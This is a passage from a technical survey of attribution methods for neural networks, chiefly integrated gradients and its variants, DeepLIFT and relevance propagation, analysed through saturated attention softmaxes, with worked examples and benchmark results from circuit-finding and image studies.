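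Here $a_u$ and $a_u'$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $x$ and $x'$ are the prompts' *embeddings* (the vectors that represent their tokens), and $\nabla_vL$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. The loss is either the negative of the task's measure of success or the KL divergence, which gives nonzero gradients on the blended prompts. Embeddings can be blended, unlike words, as long as the two prompts line up token by token.

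Hanna and colleagues used five steps. They tested circuits by replacing every connection outside the circuit with its value on the corrupted prompt. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full model on the clean prompt, and 0 means that it does no better than the model on the corrupted prompt. They compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact activation patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections:

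| Task | Example | EAP-IG compared with EAP |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Name who receives the bottle of milk | No clear gain: both level off near 0.6, while exact patching exceeds 0.8 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" → "she" | No clear gain: both exceed 0.8, but trail exact patching up to 500 connections |
| Greater-than | "from the year 1741 to the year 17" → 42 or later | Ahead by about 0.1 in small circuits |
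| Capital and country | "Tirana, the capital of" → "Albania" | Ahead by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | Far ahead: EAP fails completely below 1,000 connections |
| Category names | "diamonds, and other" → "gems" | Far ahead: EAP is only halfway to full faithfulness at 2,000 connections |

On subject-verb agreement, EAP scored the connection from the embeddings to the first feedforward block too low. Without that connection, many of the heads EAP selected had no input inside the circuit, so the procedure removed them. At 100 and 200 connections, this left the circuit empty. EAP-IG gave the missing connection a high score.

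These results are good evidence that a single gradient on the clean prompt can miss essential connections, but weaker evidence that softmax saturation is the reason. A feedforward block contains no softmax, and the gradient through it can be misleading for other reasons. Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging just two gradients, one on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt. This average matched or beat EAP-IG on every task except subject-verb agreement. As with the swapped scores, it would fail if attention moved from one saturated position to another.

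Their version of indirect object identification may not have tested such a move. The corrupted prompt replaced the second "John" with a third name, which made "Mary" and "John" about equally likely to come next. An attention head that put nearly all its attention on one token in the clean prompt could therefore have split its attention between tokens in the corrupted one, where its gradient would be large.

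EAP-IG did not consistently estimate exact patching effects more accurately than EAP. Its scores correlated better with the exact effects, above 0.8 on every task, but its ranking of all connections agreed less well with the exact ranking. The improvement was mainly among the top 50 or so connections, which matter most for a small circuit. On category names, EAP-IG with KL divergence produced more faithful circuits than exact patching. Hanna and colleagues warn that this may be because it left out components that work against the right answer.

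EAP-IG's developers found that its circuit for the greater-than task was unfaithful with two steps, but that three steps worked about as well as fifty on the three tasks they tested. They suggest that the clean and corrupted prompts lie close together, unlike a photograph and a black image, and that finding a circuit may not require an accurate integral. Other uses in language models take far more steps. *XU-RS* (2026), a method for explaining a language model's uncertainty, uses 512 to 2,048 steps per path.

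Circuit studies now commonly use five steps, but they differ in where they place them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses the recommended five steps and prints a formula with left endpoints, which includes the corrupted prompt and leaves out the clean one. Hanna and colleagues include the clean prompt and leave out the corrupted one. In the two-position example, that choice changes the estimate from 0.251 to 0.751, so a study that reports only the number of steps has not fully specified its method. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for finding and testing circuits, recommends EAP-IG as its default. It also offers a variant with a path that is not straight, which takes about twice as much computation for the same number of steps.

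### Paths through embeddings and through activations

EAP-IG loses completeness for most of the connections it scores. It moves the embeddings along a straight line, but an internal activation generally follows a curve as the embeddings change. Instead of following that curve, EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the activation's two end values. With enough steps, the scores are guaranteed to add up to the change in the loss only for the connections that leave the embeddings.

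In the two-position example, suppose that both the query and the first key grow in proportion to $\alpha$ along the embedding path. Their dot product is then $10\alpha^2$, so the first score stays low for longer than if it rose linearly. The average slope of the sigmoid along this path is 0.107. Multiplying it by the score change of 10 gives 1.07, which is more than twice the true effect, and taking more steps would not reduce the error.

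Interpolating the activation itself avoids this error. If one component moves from its corrupted to its clean value while every other component upstream or alongside it stays fixed, completeness makes the integral equal to the effect of patching that component. But activation patching computes the same effect exactly in one forward pass, so integrating along a path is slower for a single activation. The integral is useful for dividing the effect among the activation's entries, or for scoring many components that share a path.

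Apollo Research considered how much computation it takes to measure every interaction between two layers with $d$ features each. Removing features one pair at a time takes about $d^2$ forward passes, while integrated gradients takes about $d$ times the number of steps. For 1,000 features and 50 steps, removing pairs takes about a million passes and integrated gradients takes about 50,000.

For circuits, Marks and colleagues proposed a version that interpolates all the activations in one block together and repeats this for each block. In a model with 12 layers and two blocks per layer, five steps would take 120 forward and backward passes instead of EAP-IG's five. In the comparison by Hanna and colleagues, its circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's. Another version interpolates every component in the model at once, which takes less compute, but it did worse than EAP-IG on all tasks except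 indirect object identification. An inexact path through the embeddings may therefore be good enough to choose a circuit, but its scores are not reliable estimates of individual patching effects.

### ACC++: a path through one softmax

Franco and colleagues place the path inside a single attention head. Their method, ACC++, explains why the head attends to a chosen position $r$. It first splits the attention scores into contributions from earlier components. If contribution $i$ adds $c_{ij}$ to the score for position $j$, then $s_j=\sum_i c_{ij}$. The path scales all the scores together from zero to their actual values, so the attention weights along it are $A(\alpha)=\mathrm{softmax}(\alpha s)$. The attribution to contribution $i$ is

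$$\mathrm{IG}_i=\int_0^1A_r(\alpha)\Big(c_{ir}-\sum_j c_{ij}\,A_j(\alpha)\Big)d\alpha.$$

At $\alpha=0$ attention is spread evenly over all positions, so the path starts from an unsaturated softmax. The term in brackets is the difference between what a contribution adds to the chosen position's score and the attention-weighted average of what it adds to all positions' scores. A contribution that raises every score equally therefore receives zero attribution.

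Franco and colleagues evaluate the integral with the trapezoidal rule and 64 steps. This takes little computation because the formula uses only the scores from one ordinary run of the model, with no further passes through the network and no corrupted prompt. In the two-position head, the path takes the gap from 0 to 10, as before, and 64 steps reproduce the result of 0.49995.

Suppose that two earlier components supply 6 and 4 of the first score's 10 points. The formula gives them 0.30 and 0.20, in proportion to their contributions. But removing the larger one would leave a score of 4 and a weight of 0.982, only 0.018 lower. Because the softmax is so saturated, removing either component alone has little effect, but removing both would halve the weight. ACC++ therefore uses the attributions only to decide the order in which to remove contributions. It removes the highest-ranked contribution,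 recomputes the softmax, and repeats until the weight on the chosen position falls below a threshold, set at 1.5 to 2.5 times the weight the position would get if attention were spread evenly. The removed contributions become part of the circuit.

The circuits were smaller than those from the earlier method, ACC, in other models as well as in GPT-2 Small. For indirect object identification, the average number of components fell from 688 to 87 in Gemma-2 2B and from 123 to 76 in Pythia-160M, and the number of connections in Gemma-2 2B fell from 7,086 to 215. Across all the tasks and models compared, the circuits had 38% to 93% fewer components. They matched reference circuits from earlier studies about as well as ACC's circuits did.

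Integrated gradients only partly explain this, because ACC++ also splits each component's output into separate directions and tests every combination of component and direction, while ACC selected components and directions independently. The smaller circuits are also incomplete, because ACC++ does not trace which earlier components caused a feedforward block to produce the signal that directs a head's attention.

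## Where integrated gradients goes wrong

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not each feature's share. The shares depend on the path and the baseline, and common choices of either can give large attributions to features that matter little.

### One total, many divisions

Suppose an attention head has scores of 10, 10 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the first two positions are twins. Its output is 0.99998. If all three scores were 0, the output would be 0.667, so there is a change of 0.333 to explain. Different paths divide it differently:

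| Path | First twin | Second twin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores rise together from 0 to 10 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| First score rises, then the second | 0.333 | 0.00002 | 0.333 |
| Second score rises, then the first | 0.00002 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| First score rises while the second stays at 10 | 0.00002 | 0 | 0.00002 |

Every row satisfies completeness for its own endpoints. In the last row, integrating over one score gives almost zero, which is the correct effect of patching that score alone, because the other twin keeps the output high. The joint path attributes 0.167 to each twin, which matches neither the 0.00002 change in output from patching one score nor the 0.333 change from patching both.

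### Large gradients where the output is flat

In theory, integrated gradients should come mostly from the part of the path where the output changes. Miglani and colleagues tested this with the same images and networks that they used to measure where logits level off. They split each path where the logit had completed 90% of its rise, and computed separate attributions for the rising part and the flat part. The two sets of attributions add up to ordinary integrated gradients.

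The flat part accounts for only 10% of the change in the logit, yet its attribution vector had a larger norm in all three networks. The table also gives an ablation score (higher is better), which measures how much faster the output falls when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first than when the lowest-ranked ones are.

| Network | Size of flat part ÷ rising part | Ablation: full path | Ablation: rising part | Ablation: flat part |
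|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 2.48 | 0.249 | 0.284 | 0.157 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.77 | 0.146 | 0.171 | 0.088 |
| VGG-19 | 1.73 | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.081 |

Even with the split at 99% of the rise, the flat part was still 1.57 times as large as the rising part in Inception-v3. The rising part also gave more stable attributions when the experimenters added slight noise to the image. Part of the imbalance comes from length, since the flat part covered 72% of the average path in Inception-v3. The ablation test may also favour the rising part somewhat, because removing pixels moves the image towards the baseline, where the rising part's gradients come from.

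Gradients can be large even where the model's output is nearly flat along the path, because positive and negative contributions to the slope cancel. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues) gives an example in which the slope was close to zero over the last 70% of the path while the gradients remained large. The gradients at different points on the path were correlated, so those of irrelevant pixels did not average out, and the same pixels kept accumulating attribution.

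These large attributions may be correct rather than noise. For the linear function $F=3x_1-3x_2$, with a baseline of zero and both features equal to 1, the output is zero all along the path, and the attributions are 3 and −3. Both are correct, since removing either feature alone changes the output by that amount. The evidence that flat regions mislead in image networks therefore comes from the ablation results, not from the flatness alone.

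In the two-position head, only one score changes, so there is nothing to cancel. The output has made 90% of its rise when the first score reaches about 2.9, and the rest of the path, up to 10, adds only 0.05 to the total of 0.49995.

Saturation at the output can even help integrated gradients. Miglani and colleagues explained logits, but they note that a probability's gradient contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which can suppress the contribution from the flat part of the path once the probability is near 1. This may be why the earlier experiments on Inception, which used probabilities, gave more favourable results. The suppression requires a confident network, so it is not a general solution.

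### Cutting or reweighting the path

The simplest remedy, which Miglani and colleagues call *Split IG*, is to discard the flat part. The attributions then sum to 90% of the output change instead of all of it, and the analyst has to choose the threshold. Split IG also discards any real effects that appear only in the flat part, such as two features that offset each other there.

Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, replace the cut-off with a continuous weight. They multiply each gradient by $dF/d\alpha$, the slope of the output at that point on the path:

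$$\mathrm{IDG}_i=(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dF}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

The method assigns zero weight where the output is flat. On ResNet-101, it scored 0.592 on a test that adds the highest-ranked pixels to a blurred image, compared with 0.498 for integrated gradients and 0.535 for Split IG. Some of this gain came from a second change, taking more samples where the output rises fastest. In a separate comparison, the new weights alone raised the score from 0.513 to 0.546, the new sampling alone raised it to 0.532, and the two together raised it to 0.586.

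Walker and colleagues argue that their method keeps completeness when the output never decreases along the path. But the formula's attributions sum to the integral of the squared slope, which generally differs from the change in output. In the two-position head, the sum is 0.833, although the true effect is 0.49995. Rescaling would correct the total, but in the linear example $3x_1-3x_2$ both features would still get zero, although each one matters, because the slope is zero everywhere along the path.

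*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a family of methods that divide each small change in output among the features using weights that sum to one. These methods keep completeness and still assign nothing where the output does not change. One of them, *Important Direction Gradient Integration*, makes the weights proportional to the squared gradients, which loses the sign of each feature's contribution. For $F=3x_1-x_2$, raising both features from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 2. The squared gradients are 9 and 1, so the attributions are 1.8 and 0.2. The true effects are 3 and −1, so $x_2$ receives a positive attribution even though it lowers the output.

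The same description helps explain why ordinary integrated gradients behaves badly on flat stretches. Each feature's share of a step is its term divided by the sum of all the terms. When the terms nearly cancel, that sum is close to zero and the shares become very large, some positive and some negative.

### Choosing a different path

Kapishnikov and colleagues keep the gradients unweighted and change the route. Their method, *Guided IG*, starts at the baseline and repeats these steps:

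1. Compute the gradient at the current point.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, find the 10% with the smallest absolute derivatives.
3. Move only those pixels towards their final values.

Guided IG delays changing the pixels with large gradients, in the hope that those gradients will shrink first. Its path still runs from the baseline to the input, so completeness holds. To test the method, Kapishnikov and colleagues built closed paths that passed through random images and returned to their starting point. The average attribution over all such paths is zero. Guided IG came closer to zero than integrated gradients, with about a quarter of the squared error on Inception. The test partly favors Guided IG, however, because its path is chosen to accumulate little attribution, which tends to produce small errors when the correct answer is zero.

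The adaptive path has practical drawbacks. Each step depends on the gradient at the previous one, so software can't process the steps for one image in parallel. The path is also generally longer than the straight line and can pass through stranger images. On photographs, Guided IG matched the regions that people had marked as the object better than integrated gradients did (0.712 against 0.655 on Inception, where 0.5 is chance). On retina scans it did much worse than integrated gradients (0.619 against 0.833), but forcing the path through 20 evenly spaced points on the straight line raised its retina score to 0.863. These scores measure agreement with human annotations, and a network may rely on something outside the marked region.

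*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) uses the model to construct both the path and the baseline. The analyst supplies a reference image from another class. Starting from the input, the method repeatedly changes the pixels so that the network's internal representation of the image moves closer to that of the reference. The last image becomes the baseline, and the sequence of images, in reverse, becomes the path.

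Zhuo and Ge's toy example is $\max(x_1,\,x_2-1)$ at $x_1=x_2=3$. On a straight line from zero, $x_1$ is always the larger argument, so integrated gradients assigns all 3 units to $x_1$ and none to $x_2$. IG² ends at the baseline (0, 1) and gives $x_2$ some credit, which Zhuo and Ge consider more reasonable. Whether it is depends on the question being asked. Setting only $x_2$ to zero leaves the output at 3, so its single-patch effect is zero. But if $x_1$ falls to zero, $x_2$ keeps the output at 2, so $x_2$ acts as a partial backup.

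On ImageNet, IG² scored 0.115 on a deletion test where lower is better, compared with 0.205 for integrated gradients from a black image. Averaging over straight paths from real reference images scored 0.116, so a better baseline accounts for nearly all of that improvement. The adaptive path helped more on the insertion test, with 0.656 against 0.557. However, IG² requires the analyst to choose a reference, a step size and a number of steps. It also gives each input its own baseline, so two attributions from the same model may explain different comparisons.

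Newer variants continue in both directions. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), for example, builds its path from a matrix decomposition of the image so the dominant structure appears before the fine detail.

### When the baseline is already saturated

Path methods can attribute only the change in output between the baseline and the input, so they can miss a score's importance when the softmax is saturated at both. If the first score in the two-position head is 8 on the corrupted prompt and 10 on the clean one, the output changes only from 0.99966 to 0.99995. Integrated gradients therefore attributes 0.00029 to that score. This is correct for that pair of prompts, but it does not show that lowering the score to 0 would halve the output.

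Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, construct a case where integrated gradients attributes exactly zero to both features. Their function, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)$, is zero all along the path from the baseline (−1, −1) to the input (0, 0), although raising $x_1$ to 2.1 would increase the output to 0.1. They present this as a failure of integrated gradients, but it is more precisely a failure of the baseline, because the outputs at the two endpoints are equal and there is no change to divide between the features.

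Averaging over several baselines can make this worse if many of them are saturated. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) draws its baselines from the straight line between the original baseline and the input. If it draws them uniformly from scores between 0 and 10 in the two-position head, most already lie on the plateau, and the expected attribution falls from 0.49995 to 0.069. The gradient at any point on the line counts only for the baselines that come before it, so this sampling gives more weight to gradients near the input, where image networks are usually flat.

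### Baselines in language models

Language models have no obvious equivalent of the black or grey baseline used for images, which is still an image itself. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) examines the usual choice of setting every token's embedding to zero. Near that baseline, the gradients were large and fell almost entirely on the first few tokens, a pattern the paper attributes to attention sinks. These gradients dominated the integral and, in one example, obscured the word "Columbia", which the paper identifies as decisive for the model's prediction.

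This is the reverse of the problem in image networks, where the misleading gradients come from the end of the path, near the input. Split IG keeps the beginning of the path, so it would probably not help here.

*Jacobian Scopes* also compares integrated gradients with gradient times input in six models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. For 1,000 passages from each of two datasets, it replaced the highest-ranked tokens with zero vectors and measured the drop in the correct token's log probability. Integrated gradients did clearly worse in six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset and better in one. The other five were practically ties. The largest gap was in Gemma-3 1B on a word-prediction task, where integrated gradients scored 0.69 and gradient times input scored 1.56. Integrated gradients also took about 20 times as much computation.

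Those gaps depend partly on how the experiment removes tokens. When it replaced them with a padding token instead of zeros, the two methods performed almost identically in both Gemma models, and the one clear win for integrated gradients disappeared. In LLaMA-3.2 3B, integrated gradients was still far behind on both datasets. There is fairly strong evidence that running integrated gradients for 20 steps from a zero baseline is a poor use of computation in these models. This evidence does not cover paths between two real prompts, which circuit studies use.

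Pramanik and colleagues joined an irrelevant story to a science passage that contained the answer to a question, and compared how much attribution each part received. Integrated gradients gave more to the story on four models, with scores between −0.28 and −0.41. The size of these scores is hard to interpret. By the paper's definition, a method with nonnegative attributions cannot score above 1, yet the paper's own method, which has only nonnegative attributions, scores up to 5.10.

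A model trained with missing tokens offers a more natural baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked positions anywhere in a text. Its mask token's embedding therefore has a learned meaning, that the token at this position is unknown. Models that only predict the next token have no equivalent. But training presents either the mask or a real token, so the points between them on the path are blends unlike the inputs the model was trained on.

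### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Even with a better path or baseline, we cannot use integrated gradients to answer every question about a model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers someone who sees only a feature's attribution and wants to know how the output would respond if that feature moved within some distance $\delta$ of its current value. The theorem covers any method that is complete and *linear*. A method is linear here if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method based on averaging over subsets of features.

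The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature varies continuously around its current value, and the baseline has some probability of lying outside the range of interest.
- The possible models are flexible enough to combine any behaviour under consideration inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size generally are.

Under these assumptions, no rule based on the attribution can reliably distinguish two candidate behaviours. If a rule detects the first behaviour with probability at least $a$ in every model that has it, then for some models with the second behaviour it is right with probability at most $1-a$, or arbitrarily close to $1-a$. Random guessing without the attribution does equally well in the worst case.

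The proof is easiest to follow with one feature, where completeness makes the attribution equal to $f(x)-f(\bar x)$. One can keep the function fixed near $x$ and change it elsewhere so that $f(\bar x)$ gives any desired attribution. Suppose two functions of an attention score both rise from 0.5 at a score of 0 to 0.99995 at a score of 10, but one is flat near 10 and the other is still steep. Integrated gradients gives both an attribution of 0.49995, even though their gradients at 10 differ.

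The theorem therefore blocks three kinds of conclusion from the attribution alone:

- A positive attribution does not imply that raising the feature would raise the output. This matters for *recourse*, such as advising a loan applicant which way to change a feature.
- A zero attribution does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature, so it cannot clear a model of relying on a watermark in an X-ray.
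- The size of an attribution does not reveal how sensitive the output is to small changes. For sufficiently small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient does reveal this.

The theorem concerns what a user can infer from complete and linear methods. It is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. It is also a worst-case result over all the models in the class, and extra knowledge about the model can restore the inference, as it does when the model is linear. The theorem does not directly cover replacing a feature with its single baseline value, because that value lies outside the range by assumption.

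Bilodeau and colleagues also looked for the problem in trained networks, training ten on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could predict which direction was better to move a feature, and whether they could predict if the output was sensitive to that feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images. These tests changed features by about 10% of their range, so they provide little evidence about large replacements such as activation patches.

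One alternative to integrated gradients is to query the model directly. One example tests whether a 5% change in any of ten features could move the output by more than 1%, in a model whose output never changes faster than its input. With about 20,000 evaluations, the test detects a sensitive model over 90% of the time and never flags an insensitive one. Most of those evaluations are used to search the range of possible changes. Activation patching avoids this search by fixing the replacement value in advance.

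## Replacing the local derivative: DeepLIFT, relevance propagation and second-order corrections

Integrated gradients replaces a single misleading gradient with the average of many, and each extra gradient takes another forward and backward pass. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation use a single backward pass but replace the local derivative at each nonlinear step. Second-order methods keep the ordinary gradient and add a correction for curvature. All of these methods have a large error to correct in the two-position head, where the gradient predicts a drop of 0.00045 and the real drop is 0.49995.

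### DeepLIFT: the slope between two runs

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, introduced DeepLIFT, which compares a run on the input with a run on a reference input, such as a black image. For a nonlinear function of one variable, $y=f(x)$, its *Rescale rule* replaces the derivative with the ratio of the two changes,

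$$m=\frac{y-\bar y}{x-\bar x},$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the values on the reference. On a graph, the derivative is the slope of the tangent at $x$, and $m$ is the slope of the straight line that joins the two points. In a linear layer, $m$ is just the weight. These ratios combine by a chain rule of the same form as the one for derivatives, so one backward pass gives a contribution for every neuron. The contributions satisfy completeness.

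With two positions, the attention weight is a sigmoid of the score gap, so the rule applies directly. The ratio of the change in weight to the change in gap is (0.99995 − 0.5)/10 = 0.049995, and multiplying it by the change of 10 gives the true effect, 0.49995. The rule also recovers the true effect when the patch swaps the two scores. The gap then goes from −10 to 10, the ratio is again 0.049995, and the total is 0.9999, even though the curve is almost flat at both ends. DeepLIFT needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching.

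The result is exact because the sigmoid has only one input. DeepLIFT computes its ratios from two complete runs, between which everything changes at once, while activation patching changes one component and leaves the others alone. DeepLIFT therefore assigns 0.30 and 0.20 to two earlier components that supply 6 and 4 of the first score's 10 points, as integrated gradients does, although removing either one alone would barely change the weight.

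Shrikumar and colleagues count this as an advantage. In their example, the output rises with $x_1+x_2$ until the sum reaches 1 and then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero, and setting either input to zero doesn't change the output. They regard both results as failures to detect saturated inputs, and DeepLIFT gives each input 0.5. But zero is the right answer for someone who wants to predict the effect of a single patch.

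Like integrated gradients, the Rescale rule attributes all of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ to one of the inputs when the reference is zero. A second rule, *RevealCancel*, avoids this problem and gives each input half of the minimum. It separates the positive and negative parts of a neuron's input and averages the effect of adding each part before and after the other. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, RevealCancel was better than the other backward-pass methods at finding pixels whose removal would turn one digit into another. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input on that test, which Shrikumar and colleagues took as a sign that saturation is uncommon on this dataset.

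The DeepLIFT paper recommends explaining the logits instead of the softmax outputs, mainly because probabilities are bounded rather than because gradients vanish. DeepLIFT's contributions must sum to the change in the output, and a probability cannot change by more than 1. Suppose a sigmoid output has the logit $x_1+x_2$, with a reference of zero for both inputs. At $x_1=50$ and $x_2=0$, the first input receives 0.5. At $x_1=x_2=100$, each input receives 0.25, so the attribution to $x_1$ halves although its contribution to the logit has doubled. For softmax, the paper also recommends subtracting the average contribution over all classes, which is equivalent to explaining the mean-centred logit.

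### The same function written in two ways

DeepLIFT's published rules cover linear layers and functions of one variable. A softmax over several scores is neither, so the software has to break it into simpler steps, and the attributions can depend on the choice of steps.

The swapped scores show how much this can matter. The first attention weight can be written as a sigmoid of the gap or as an exponential:

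$$A_1=\sigma(s_1-s_2)=\exp\!\big(s_1-\log(e^{s_1}+e^{s_2})\big).$$

In the first form, the sigmoid, the two scores enter symmetrically, and the Rescale rule gives each of them 0.49995. In the second form, $s_1$ appears twice. The sum $e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}$ is the same in both runs, so the rule uses the ordinary gradient for the logarithm and gives 0.90 to the first score and 0.10 to the second. The attributions add up to 0.9999 in both forms. Patching either score alone would lower the output by 0.49995, so the sigmoid form happens to give the better answer.

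Sundararajan and colleagues required implementation invariance to rule out this kind of discrepancy. Integrated gradients satisfies the requirement, but DeepLIFT does not. The ambiguity disappears when only one score in the row changes, because unchanged scores contribute nothing and the changed score receives the whole difference. In most pairs of prompts, though, many scores change together.

### Relevance propagation through an attention head

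*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts from an output value, usually a logit, and distributes it backwards layer by layer. In a linear layer, each input receives a share in proportion to what it added to the sum:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}}{\sum_k x_kw_{kj}}\,R_j.$$

Relevance propagation is meant to keep total relevance the same from layer to layer. Attention complicates this because the head multiplies the attention weights by the values, and both depend on the input. The main variants differ in how they treat the attention weights.

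Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) found in *XAI for Transformers* that gradient times input fails to preserve total relevance in attention heads and normalisation layers. For attention heads, they treat the attention weights as constants, a method later papers call CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. With the weights fixed, the head is a linear function of its values, and they note that the query then receives zero relevance. In the two-position head, the first value receives the whole output of 0.99995 and the scores receive nothing. The gradient through the scores was already close to zero in this head, and CP-LRP sets it to exactly zero. It does the same in every other head, even at a gap of 0, where the ordinary gradient is most informative.

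Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, try to keep the query-key pathway. Their method gives half of the head's relevance to the values and half to the attention weights. It then passes the second half through the softmax with a first-order Taylor expansion,

$$R_{s_j}=s_j\Big(R_{A_j}-A_j\sum_i R_{A_i}\Big),$$

and divides the result equally between the query and the key. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, point out that this softmax rule is equivalent to gradient times input at that layer. It therefore inherits the vanished derivative. In the two-position head, the first attention weight receives 0.49998, and the rule gives the first score

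$$10\times 0.49998\times(1-0.99995)\approx 0.00023.$$

That is half the estimate from attribution patching and about 2,200 times smaller than the true effect.

Nearly all the relevance that entered the softmax is lost. As Arras and colleagues explain, one can justify the loss by treating the softmax as if it had a bias, since it produces nonzero weights even when every score is zero. But with both scores at zero, the first weight would be 0.5, half its current value, whereas an expansion around the saturated scores assigns almost the whole weight to the bias.

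The rule also multiplies by the score itself, so adding the same constant to every score changes the attributions even though the attention weights stay the same. For example, adding 100 to both scores changes the attributions from 0.00023 and 0 to 0.0025 and −0.0023.

In a saturated head, then, neither variant provides useful information about the query. AttnLRP still propagates only half as much relevance back through the values as CP-LRP. The residual connection around the head keeps its full share in both, so AttnLRP assigns less relevance to information that arrived through attention than CP-LRP does.

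### Agreement with leave-one-out effects

Achtibat and colleagues reported that AttnLRP was more faithful than the alternatives on several models, including LLaMA 2 and Mixtral 8x7B. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested the two variants against a counterfactual measure, using BERT, an older 12-layer language model, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The first test removed one token at a time with the attention mask, measured the change in the predicted logit, and correlated these *leave-one-out* effects with the attributions. A second test removed tokens cumulatively. Its score is the gap between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first, and a larger gap is better.

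| Method | SST: correlation | SST: removal gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

On SST, a set of short review sentences, dropping the query-key pathway more than doubled the correlation. On the longer IMDB reviews, it made almost no difference. On the removal test, however, AttnLRP is slightly ahead on SST. Leave-one-out effects score below both variants on that test, and by a wide margin on IMDB. Which tokens matter individually is evidently a poor guide to which tokens matter together, so neither measure is the ground truth for the other.

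You and colleagues conclude that propagation through the softmax is a major source of error. Their comparison does not quite isolate this source, because switching from AttnLRP to CP-LRP also doubles the relevance passed through the values. When they switched the rule one layer at a time, the correlation improved most in the middle and later layers, several of which had relatively flat attention. The linearisation error they describe also concerns flat attention, where scores are large but similar. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about saturated heads, in which AttnLRP's softmax term is close to zero anyway. It is consistent with Tanyel and Ayvaz's finding that patches kept most of their effect when later attention weights stayed fixed.

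Splitting a product equally between its factors also makes the attributions depend on the order of multiplication. For $x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24. If the network multiplies the first two numbers first, the inputs receive 6, 6 and 12. If it starts with the last two, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Setting any of the three to zero would remove all 24. You et al. confirmed the problem in small attention networks without a softmax, where the factors can be multiplied in any order. The attributions from two orders of the same computation had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical results for both orders but was still inaccurate, with a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out.

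Edin and colleagues add that neither the CP-LRP paper nor the AttnLRP paper measured what each of its rules contributed to the overall improvement.

### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) applies these rules to attribution patching. Its method, *relevance patching*, still multiplies the difference between two activations by a coefficient from one backward pass, but the coefficient comes from LRP instead of the gradient. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) groups RelP with AttnLRP and GIM, the method that Edin and colleagues proposed, because all three manually modify the backward pass in gradient times input.

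Like CP-LRP, RelP holds the attention weights constant, and it does the same for the scale factor in each normalisation layer. For activation functions, it uses a rule that resembles DeepLIFT. The common activation GELU has the form $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ rises from 0 to 1. RelP treats $\Phi(x)$ as a constant, so the coefficient is GELU$(x)/x$, the slope of the line from the origin to the current point. RelP therefore replaces the local derivative with a longer-range slope in the feedforward blocks, but with zero in the attention softmax.

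The test used 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification in eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. For feedforward block outputs in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with activation patching, while RelP had a correlation of 0.956. The improvement was also large for the *residual stream*, the running total to which every component adds, but smaller for attention outputs.

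A method that assigns exactly zero to every query can thus agree very well with activation patching, partly because the test did not patch any queries or keys. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also mention an earlier suggestion that attribution patching fails on the residual stream mainly because of normalisation, which RelP handles differently. The prompts may have helped as well. The corrupted version swaps the two names, and if it swaps every occurrence, the right answer is in the same position in both prompts. The runs then differ more in which name the heads copy than in where they attend. The result is good evidence that normalisation and activation functions cause large errors, but it does not test the saturated query.

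On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP found circuits of interpretable features about as faithful as those found by integrated gradients with ten steps, but RelP needed only one backward pass.

### Graphs with frozen attention

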